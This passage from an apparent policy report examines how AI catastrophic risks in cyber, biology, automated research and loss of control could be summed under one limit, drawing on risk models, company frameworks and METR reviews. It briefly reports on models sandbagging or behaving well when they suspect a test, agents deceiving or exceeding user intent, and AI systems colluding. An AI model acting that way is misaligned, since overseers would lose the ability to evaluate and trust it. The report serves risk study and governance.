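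Interactions can also reduce risk. A model that helps attackers find flaws in a laboratory's computers can help the laboratory fix them. Jackson and colleagues warn that leaving out interactions can make estimates too low or too high.

### Why risk models usually assume independence

Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has three steps, and assessors think a system is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 20% chance. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5% for the whole attack. But the whole attack has a 51.2% chance of success with a strong system and a 0.8% chance with a weak one, so the correct figure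 is the average of those two, 26%, or about twice as high.

The same mistake can affect several domains at once, as in the earlier example of a model that concealed its abilities in every test.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* combines its estimates with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each factor many times and calculates the overall risk each time. Such a simulation can account for correlation only if the analyst builds it in. In the example, a simulation that draws each step separately gives 12.5%, while one that first draws whether the model is strong or weak gives 26%.

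Correlations between parameters are difficult to model. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues point out that estimating all these correlations can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose of including them. Bayesian networks, which represent how each factor depends on others, have a similar problem, because the number of probabilities that experts must supply can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

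*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise names dependence between the steps of a scenario as an obstacle to measuring AI risk, and Ziosi and colleagues list interdependence as a problem on which there is no consensus. Anterola and colleagues have two misuse models, and in the one for cyberattacks they neglect the correlation between steps. In the one for biological attacks, they estimate each step for a particular type of attacker who has already completed the earlier steps, which should capture the fact that a skilled team is likely to do well throughout. They leave open whether experts can make such estimates.

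Even without a complete model, a regulator could require the teams for each pair of domains to meet, look for scenarios that neither has counted, and add them to the shared list. Four domains make only six pairs. This would miss combinations of three domains, but it would probably have caught the laboratory intrusion.

### Automated AI research

AI systems that automate AI research could raise the risk in every domain. Anterola and colleagues treat automated research differently from cyber and biological misuse because it has no particular pathway to harm. Faster progress could make misuse more dangerous by giving defenders less time to prepare for each new model. It could also make new models harder to understand and therefore to control. Automated research is unprecedented, so Anterola and colleagues don't think anyone can yet model how it would cause harm. They propose a limit on the pace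 of AI progress instead.

The EU's Code of Practice lists self-improvement, and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI, among the sources of loss of control. But automated research can also add risk without any loss of control. If it leads to a better cyber model that criminals use, the extra risk has to appear in the cyber estimate.

One way to include automated research there is to treat it as a multiplier. The table gives an invented example, with annual risks expressed per 100,000.

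| | Without automated research | Multiplier | With automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Biological | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chemical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | | 12.5 |

When automated research raises the risk in all four domains, the developer still complies with a cap of 5 on each domain but exceeds a limit of 10 on the total. Separate caps are therefore weakest against a cause that raises every risk by a moderate amount.

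But the multipliers are guesses, and the total depends heavily on them. If the multiplier for loss of control could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10, the total could be from 10 to 18.5. Some multipliers might be below 1, since automated research could also produce better safeguards.

The multipliers also change over time. Suppose the risk from AI doubles with each year's worth of progress, while safeguards stay the same. After two years at the normal pace, the risk is four times as high. If research goes twice as fast, it is sixteen times as high. The current model might still meet a yearly limit, because most of the additional risk comes from its successors. Each successor will have to meet the limit too, but by then the developer will have had less time to build and test safeguards, and competitors may have moved just as fast.

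The best argument for giving automated research its own limit is that a limit on pace can take effect before anyone knows which domain the harm will come from. It also doesn't require multipliers. But it applies regardless of what the research is for, so a developer that used automated research mainly to improve safeguards could reach the limit as quickly as one that used it to build more dangerous models.

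A regulator can use both methods if each serves a different purpose. When automated research reaches a certain pace, the developer would have to pause or add safeguards, and re-estimate the risk in every domain. The new estimates would include the effects of faster research and count towards the limit on the total. Automated research shouldn't also have its own share of that total, because the same harm would be counted twice. In the example, it adds 5.5 in 100,000, which the four domains already include, so a fifth entry would wrongly raise the total from 12.5 to 18.

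## Whether risks in different domains can be estimated on one scale

A limit on the total requires a risk figure for every domain, in units that can be added together. The figures in the earlier tables met that requirement because they were invented. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues looked for real figures while trying to derive common minimum thresholds for cyber, biology and automated AI research. Their figure for cyber was in dollars per year, they had no figure for biology, and their figure for automated research was a rate of progress.

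### The cyber estimate

The calculation begins with the earlier estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide losses (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) and applies the formula given at the start: attempts × chance of success × harm per success. The estimate is based on British and American surveys of victims and excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, then estimate how much AI adds to each. The table shows five of the pathways for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026), assuming anyone could use it through the developer's servers.

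| Pathway | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for account access | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
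| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2 million |

The ten estimates add up to $67.9 billion a year, with a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion that reflects only the uncertainty in the baseline. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten baseline figures to sum to $500 billion, and most of the figures for AI's contribution are their own judgements. They say that nobody should base release decisions on the estimates without independent validation.

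The estimated success rate can depend heavily on the method. The 60% figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they instead multiply estimates for each stage of such an attack. With the lower figure, the extra harm from the two pathways that use this rate would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The total would fall only to about $52 billion, because almost $50 billion of it comes from phishing, fraud and other crimes that need little skill.

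Using the $67.9 billion estimate of expected harm in a limit on catastrophic risk is a problem because the estimate doesn't show how often AI would add a catastrophe. Only the last two pathways in the table have an average harm above $1 billion, the figure in the state laws. AI adds one success in these two pathways combined about every 380 years, and they account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion. But some attacks through software suppliers could also cost more than $1 billion. If one in ten of the successful ones did, AI would add a billion-dollar attack about every 27 years. The estimate of expected harm would not change, as long as the average harm per successful supplier attack stayed at $500 million.

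The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber doesn't use the dollar estimate. Developers would have to add safeguards once a model could sometimes complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold, the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate must be above zero. This fails because, with the method they specify, any success puts the lower end above zero. One completion in ten runs puts it at about 0.25%.

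So even in the domain with the best data, the proposed limit is a capability threshold rather than a limit on risk.

### Nine models built on expert judgement

The stage-by-stage figures behind the 8.4% come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It applies *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which is meant to work for all four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The methodology was applied to cyber first because AI is already raising the risk there and the field is well suited to quantification.

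Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. No data links an AI system's benchmark score to any of these, so experts estimate them. For a given benchmark task, they imagine that attackers have an AI system that can solve it and every easier task, and estimate the factor. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. One ransomware model required 50 such estimates from each expert, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation described earlier picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's estimates.

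*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this reliance on experts by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on them. But experts in AI and cybersecurity are scarce. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts, and one human checked the results.

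Where humans and the language model both gave estimates, their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. The model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The humans' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

The models suggest that AI available in autumn 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in simple phishing. The risk fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. Another was statistical. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

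mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely 10, but could be anything from 0 to 100. The mean is 23.3. If an expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to 11, but gives a range of only 5 to 30, the mean falls to 13.2. The estimated risk falls even though the best guess rises. If a regulator added estimates from different domains, some of the differences between them could likewise come from how experts express uncertainty.

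Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their nine scenarios also don't add up to the total cyber risk, because they had to define each one narrowly to be able to estimate it. And one of their two benchmarks has little room left to measure improvement. The best model they considered solved 55% of it in 2025, but Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93%.

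### Why biology has no number

Incident reports will eventually show whether an estimate of ransomware losses is wrong, but there is almost no data for checking estimates of biological risk. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the structure of a biological model but leave out the values.

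They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Some stages depend mostly on information, where AI already helps a lot, and others on materials or laboratory skill. Suppose a simpler attack has one informational stage with a 50% chance of success and three practical stages with a 10% chance each, so the whole attempt succeeds 0.05% of the time. If AI makes the informational stage certain to succeed, this only doubles to 0.1%. If AI also doubles the chance of success at each practical stage, it rises to 0.8%. The risk estimate therefore depends mostly on the practical stages, which existing tests measure worst.

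The evidence on complete attacks is limited. A 2024 RAND experiment found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a language model. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and those who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, and a model may underperform when it detects a test. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on better estimates in connection with the EU AI Act.

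Anterola and colleagues suggest that, once those estimates exist, a biological threshold might apply when AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, provided the increase comes from the practical stages. How much risk a doubling adds depends on the starting probability. Doubling an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 adds a thousand times as much risk as doubling a chance of 1 in a million. A regulator therefore needs to know the starting probability to include biological risk in a total, but nobody can check it.

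For automated AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at five times the trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with an index of benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. This pace, about 44 points a year, is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 and so below the threshold. Points per year don't convert into deaths or dollars, but this matters less than the gap in biology because the harm from faster research should appear in the other domains' estimates.

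### How firmly anyone can bound the risk from misalignment

For loss of control, there is even less to add up. The closest 2026 counterparts to the cyber models are assessments of particular companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by how deceptive it was. The plot can show that one incident was worse than another, but not how many minor incidents are as bad as a serious one.

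Anthropic states its own conclusions in words rather than numbers. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of the actual training each suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

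Whether four such judgements together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds, and that "somewhat unlikely" means evidence that halves the odds and "unlikely" means evidence that divides them by five. If the four are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100, and the probability is about 1%. If all four would fail for the same reason, such as models behaving well whenever they suspect a test, together they may lower the odds only as much as the strongest one does, by a factor of five, which leaves a probability of about 17%. Anthropic lists unexpectedly widespread awareness of tests as a limitation of its argument.

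Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

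The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Even so, it is good evidence about the state of the field, because the reviewers agreed with the conclusion and still didn't think the argument established it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and says it is hard to bound such risks confidently even a few months ahead. A limit on yearly risk would require a bound for twelve months.

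METR has had similar trouble assessing the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low". In November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July had been low. But *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Better access evidently helps an outsider reach a judgement, but a regulator couldn't add a rating of "low" to a figure of $67.9 billion.

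### What the least certain estimate does to a sum

Suppose assessors do give numbers, and their median estimate of the risk in each of three domains is about 3.2 in 100,000 a year. They are fairly sure about cyber, less sure about biology, and very unsure about loss of control, for which their 90% interval is the earlier range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The table assumes that the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution), and all its figures are per 100,000 a year.

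| | Median | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.2 | 1.6 to 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Biological | 3.2 | 0.3 to 32 | 8.4 |
| Loss of control | 3.2 | 0.1 to 100 | 28.7 |
| Sum | 9.5 | | 40.5 |

If the limit on the total is 10 in 100,000, the developer passes when the regulator adds the medians and fails by a factor of four when it adds the means. The means are the correct figures to add, because someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should give the event a 5% probability, which is the mean. But medians are closer to what most people report as their best guess, so a developer could add three honest best guesses and get a total that is much too low.

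Loss of control makes up about 70% of the correct total, although it has the same median as the other two risks. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, it also accounts for more than 99% of the variance, so knowing the cyber risk exactly would barely reduce the uncertainty in the total. If a regulator set a limit on the total, whether the estimate met it would depend mostly on how uncertain the regulator was about loss of control.

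That may be justified, because if the risk could really be 1 in 1,000, it deserves most of the attention. But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where there is the least evidence. If better evidence narrowed the interval to a factor of ten around the same median, the mean for loss of control would fall from 28.7 to about 4, even if the models and their safeguards stayed the same.

### Why tiers don't add up

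Developers could avoid these numbers by combining tiers such as "low", "high" and "critical". Tiers like these form an ordinal scale, so "critical" is worse than "high", but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Any scores that keep the order are equally valid, yet different scores can give opposite answers about which of two models is riskier. The table compares a model with one critical and one low risk to a model with two high risks.

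| Scores for low, high, critical | One critical, one low | Two high |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 7 | 10 |

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's ratings over time. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between the company's two reports. Without a number for each rating, nobody can tell whether the increase was small or hundredfold, or how much of a limit on total risk it would use up.

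Tiers are useful for calculating a total if each one has numerical bounds. Suppose "low" means less than 1 in 100,000 a year and "moderate" means 1 to 10 in 100,000. Two low risks and two moderate ones add up to between 2 and 22 in 100,000. That range is wide, but a regulator with a limit of 30 in 100,000 could approve the model. However, developers would have to defend the bounds, which requires the estimates the tiers were supposed to replace.

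### An exchange rate between deaths and dollars

Even perfect estimates would come in different units. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and would measure biological harm in casualties, because converting deaths into dollars adds another number for people to dispute. They relate the two units using California's SB 53, which treats more than 50 deaths and more than $1 billion of damage as equally catastrophic.

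That implies an exchange rate of about $20 million per death. New York's original threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage implied $10 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, implies roughly $100 million. None of these texts explicitly puts a price on life, and both state laws count a serious injury the same as a death. But a regulator that wants a single total has to choose a rate, and that choice can determine which domain looks worse.

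Suppose AI adds the estimated $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, which equals 2,000 expected deaths a year.

| Value per death | Cyber | Biological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $68 billion | $20 billion | $88 billion |
| $20 million | $68 billion | $40 billion | $108 billion |
| $100 million | $68 billion | $200 billion | $268 billion |

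At the two lower rates, the cyber risk is larger than the pandemic risk and comes mostly from ordinary fraud. At the highest rate, the pandemic risk is about three times as large as the cyber risk.

A fixed rate also stops making sense for the largest harms. At $20 million per death, the death of 8 billion people would cost $160,000 trillion, more than a thousand times what the world produces in a year. A permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would involve no deaths to count and perhaps little financial loss, although many people would consider it one of the worst possible outcomes.

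A regulator can avoid the exchange rate by setting two aggregate limits across all domains, one on expected deaths and one on financial damage. This would also suit the experts in the survey described at the start, who wanted different thresholds for different kinds of harm. Loss of control without deaths would need its own limit.

### What weak estimates count against

One argument that a total limit is premature is that it would be hard to enforce. If a regulator blocked a model because its estimated total risk was 40 in 100,000, the developer could present estimates from its own experts, with a narrower range for loss of control and a total of 9 in 100,000. Neither side could show that the other was wrong. A court might reasonably refuse to enforce such a limit, and a developer that wanted to comply wouldn't know how.

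But the same weakness affects any claim that separate capability thresholds keep risk acceptable. Murray and colleagues point out that a developer that doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. A developer that releases a model just below its biological threshold is assuming that the remaining risk is tolerable, which is a claim about likelihood and severity even if the developer never puts a number on it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower of its two weapons thresholds. METR accepted Anthropic's rating on misalignment on the grounds that the models weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous, and that reason will also no longer hold as they improve.

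A bad estimate of loss-of-control risk undermines a limit on total risk but leaves a separate cyber limit usable. A developer can also defend a capability threshold as a trigger for more work, without claiming that the risk below it is acceptable. But the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code require a judgement that the remaining risk is tolerable, and making that judgement takes much the same evidence under separate thresholds as under a total limit.

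### Results that would settle the matter

Some of this evidence can be collected. The cyber estimate implies that a model like Mythos Preview, if public, would raise worldwide losses by about 14%. That increase would be undetectable because the baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten, but individual pathways are easier to check. Successful ransomware attacks on large companies should rise by about 12% if 60% of the extra attempts succeed, but by less than 2% if only 8.4% do. Insurers and incident-response firms might be able to distinguish these cases, although defenders will also be using AI.

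In biology, two independent panels could estimate every stage of the same attack, with and without AI, and compare their answers. If they differed by a factor of three, a regulator could use the higher figure. If they differed by a factor of a thousand, biology would have the same problem as loss of control. Agreement wouldn't prove that either panel was right, since both might share mistaken assumptions.

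For misalignment, evaluators could test their methods on models that someone else has secretly trained to misbehave. If they caught all of 30 such models, they could be 95% confident that their methods miss fewer than about 10% of similar ones. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would need to catch all of about 3,000 models. These tests could show that an assessment is much better than guesswork, but they are unlikely to support limits as low as 1 in 10,000. A misaligned model that nobody designed might also be harder to catch.

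The most direct test of separate thresholds would be to estimate the total risk from a model that is just below all of them. If even the high estimate were acceptable to a regulator, a limit on the total would add little. If even the low estimate were unacceptable, the separate thresholds would be too loose. Because estimates of the risk from loss of control vary by a factor of a thousand, the acceptable level will probably fall between the low and high estimates of total risk.

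## Hazards that are not on the list

A risk estimate can only include hazards that somebody has thought to assess. Suppose a developer reports a total risk of 9 in 100,000 a year from its four domains, with each domain within its own cap and the total within a limit of 10 in 100,000. If its model also creates a risk of 3 in 100,000 from an unlisted hazard, the true total is 12 in 100,000, which is above the limit. Separate limits don't restrict the extra risk because it has no cap, and the limit on the total doesn't either because the estimate leaves it out.

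The two designs differ once someone finds the hazard. Under a limit on the total, the developer has to add the new risk to its estimate and cut 2 units of risk somewhere. Under separate limits, the developer doesn't have to do anything until the regulator writes a new cap, and that cap raises the permitted total unless the regulator lowers the others.

A regulator can also word a limit to cover harm from any cause. California's definition of catastrophic risk names three causes, so if a faulty model gave hospitals the wrong doses and killed 60 patients, those deaths probably wouldn't count. A definition without a list of causes would include them. But a developer couldn't estimate a risk it hadn't thought of, so the broader wording would mostly help after someone had discovered the hazard.

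### Unassessed, undefined and unimagined hazards

If a developer hasn't assessed its own model for a well-known hazard, it can enter a deliberately high figure for that hazard and replace it when it has a proper estimate.

Other suspected hazards are too vague to estimate. For example, people worry that AI systems from different companies might collude, but it is unclear what catastrophe this would cause or how often. A high placeholder figure for such a hazard would be little more than a guess. The developer can instead commit to defining the hazard by a certain date.

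Neither approach works for a hazard that nobody has imagined. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, their great advantage was that they were neither toxic nor flammable. Nobody identified damage to the ozone layer as a danger until the 1970s. A careful risk assessment from 1930 could have been correct about every hazard it covered and still have missed the most important one.

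### The open search in the EU Code

Measure 2.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to assess four specified risks and search for others. A developer first lists the risks its model could pose, then analyses their characteristics, then decides which are systemic. It must consider serious incidents, near misses, what it has learned from models already on the market, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

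Appendix 1 guides the search. Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to public mental health and non-human welfare.

Appendix 1.2 narrows the list by requiring a systemic risk to have three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and have effects that can spread at scale through the businesses and people who rely on the model. Six other characteristics can contribute, including speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off other risks.

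Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk and states that there may be more. The list includes 14 capabilities (such as long-term planning), 10 tendencies (such as acting without regard to the law) and 13 other factors (such as the number of users). Appendix 1.4 defines the four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The list of sources is useful for hazards that developers suspect but can't define, because it starts from what a model can do instead of from a known harm. But the filter in Appendix 1.2 can remove real dangers. For example, millions of people could become so dependent on chatbots that suicides rise. Public mental health is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, but if older and cheaper models cause the same harm, a developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities and drop it.

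The developer assesses any further risk it identifies in much the same way as the specified ones, and counts it towards the overall risk. The required safety margin applies to each identified risk, so it doesn't cover risks that the developer's search missed. A cautious developer could still allow for undiscovered risks when judging the overall risk, since the Code sets only a minimum for the information developers must consider.

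The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but developers do this as part of analysing a risk they have already identified. A team exploring a model's cyber abilities may well find a new kind of cyberattack but is less likely to find a hazard in a field that nobody is testing.

### Case-by-case decisions in launch regulation

The US limit of 100 expected casualties per million rocket launches covers debris, toxic release and blast. The FAA decides about public risk from any other hazard "on a case-by-case basis" (eCFR, section 450.101). An operator whose rocket carried radioactive material, for example, couldn't assume the extra risk was allowed just because no limit covered it.

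An AI regulator could copy this by requiring developers to report any new hazard and wait for a decision. But section 450.101 doesn't require the FAA to fit the new risk within the existing limit. The FAA could approve a launch with a risk of 95 in a million from the three listed hazards and 20 in a million from another, although the total would be 115 in a million.

Some operators also have to search for hazards. If an operator can't protect the public well enough by containing the vehicle, aborting the flight or adjusting the launch for wind, section 450.109 requires a flight hazard analysis. The analysis must cover all reasonably foreseeable hazards from nine sources, including software, human factors and reused parts, as well as interactions between them. In its application, the operator has to describe how it will identify new hazards throughout the vehicle's life, so the FAA can judge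 the quality of the search before the operator has found anything.

After each flight, the launch operator compares the data with its assumptions and has to resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. AI developers have far more data than launch operators, but no equivalent of a planned flight path to compare it with. A regulator could require them to write down, before a release, how they expect people to use the model and what kinds of incident they expect. They would then have to explain any large differences between those expectations and what happened before releasing the next model.

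### Categories that developers have added, demoted or dropped

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised a continual process for finding "unknown-unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that were still unknown. Since version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
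- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe by the framework's definition.
- The harm would not be possible in the same form with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The second criterion means that OpenAI might not track a dangerous capability that has no good test. The fifth excludes harms that build up slowly and can still be reversed.

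OpenAI puts five of the capabilities that fail these criteria in "research categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (performing differently on tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. These have no High or Critical thresholds, but OpenAI has listed potential responses for each. For instance, if OpenAI finds that a model can sandbag, it may assume the model has the highest plausible level of ability instead of relying on the test score.

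The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their treatment of six hazards.

| Hazard | Company | Earlier treatment | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | OpenAI | Tracked category | Removed in April 2025; in a separate framework since May 2026 as harmful manipulation |
| Nuclear and radiological | OpenAI | Part of a tracked category | Research category since April 2025; also in the separate framework |
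| Self-improvement | OpenAI | Part of "model autonomy" | Tracked category since April 2025 |
| Autonomous replication | OpenAI | Part of "model autonomy" | Research category since April 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic | Under study, without a threshold | Dropped in February 2026; still no threshold in July |
| Misaligned AI | Anthropic | Assessment required once a model passed a threshold for automated research | Has its own threshold |

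OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it didn't meet the criteria and because the company thought many of the problems need solutions across society. It continued to prohibit political manipulation and to investigate misuse. Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers manipulation, but still described the Preparedness Framework, which omits persuasion, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

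Anthropic has not restored its cyber category. Anterola and colleagues quote version 2.2 of its policy, which acknowledged that advanced cyber capabilities "could pose serious risks" but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either, and Anthropic's short public summary of that version doesn't mention cyber. Mythos Preview followed two months later and completed most runs of the simulated network attack described earlier.

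Anthropic knows that cyber abilities are a hazard and tests for them, though it has set no threshold. Under its current policy, it must also explain in each risk report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess.

In all six changes, the companies split, promoted, demoted or dropped hazards they already knew about. A regulator that limits total risk could require a developer that drops a category to keep counting its risk, so that shortening the list wouldn't make room for more risk elsewhere.

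### Holding back part of the total

A regulator can also leave part of the total risk limit unallocated to cover unlisted hazards. This is only a proposal, because nobody has set a numerical limit on the total risk from AI.

Suppose the limit is 10 units, where one unit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The regulator holds back 2 units and divides the other 8 among the listed domains. A developer then discovers that AI agents trading electricity for different companies can push one another into causing long blackouts, a hazard that adds 1.6 units of risk.

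| | At the start | After the discovery | After refilling the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Biological | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Chemical | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Electricity trading | | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reserve | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The blackout risk existed before anyone found it. If the developer was using its caps in full, the true total was already 9.6 units, within the limit of 10. Without a reserve, the developer could have used all 10 units on the listed domains, and the true total would have been 11.6.

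The reserve also gives the developer time, because the regulator doesn't have to lower the other caps as soon as a new hazard is found. But the regulator should eventually refill the reserve, since finding one hazard doesn't mean there are no more. In the example, that means cutting each of the original caps by a fifth. If the new risk were 3 units, the reserve would cover only 2 of them, and the developer would have to remove the remaining unit immediately.

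Reserving part of the total risk limit for unlisted hazards makes the listed ones more expensive to control. If halving a risk doubles the cost of controlling it, as in the earlier examples, reducing every listed hazard's share by a fifth raises the total cost by a quarter.

### How large the reserve should be

One way to choose how much to hold back is to check how much earlier lists missed. Suppose hazards that were absent from the list three years ago make up 1.5 of the 10 units of risk in today's estimate. Then the old list missed 15% of the risk known today, and a regulator that updates its list every three years might hold back 1.5 units. The changes in AI developers' categories provide almost no data for this, because they were not discoveries. The comparison also leaves out hazards that nobody has found yet.

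Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing method uses the number of species that appear exactly once:

chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all observations

Suppose a database contains 200 serious AI incidents, and 12 kinds of incident appear in it only once. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. But if the incidents were sorted more finely, such as by splitting phone scams by language, more kinds would appear only once and the estimate would rise. The estimate also assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones, which is doubtful when models keep gaining abilities. And new kinds of incident may account for much more or less than 6% of the catastrophic risk, because catastrophes are too rare to appear in the database.

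People can write scenarios for hazards that have not yet caused incidents. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They want to move as many as possible from the third group to the second. They model their approach on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a detailed imaginary attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta.

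In Carpenter and colleagues' version, an agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The agency then updates its estimate of the total risk, publishes the results and writes another story. Carpenter and colleagues separate the writing from the estimating so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability.

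They also calculate what an analyst misses without this process. If the imagined catastrophes have a yearly frequency λ and an average loss ξ, and the analyst would have thought of a share π of them anyway, the analyst underestimates the expected loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the scenarios together describe one catastrophe per 1,000 years with an average loss of $500 billion, which is an expected loss of $500 million a year. If the analyst would have thought of 40% of them, the estimate is $300 million a year too low.

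However, the process doesn't determine how large the reserve should be. Its estimate deliberately leaves out everything nobody has imagined, and the mathematical model takes that remainder as given. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who write many scenarios may become overconfident about what is left, and that new scenarios may resemble familiar ones. A misaligned AI system might prefer actions that humans haven't imagined, so some scenarios may have to stay secret.

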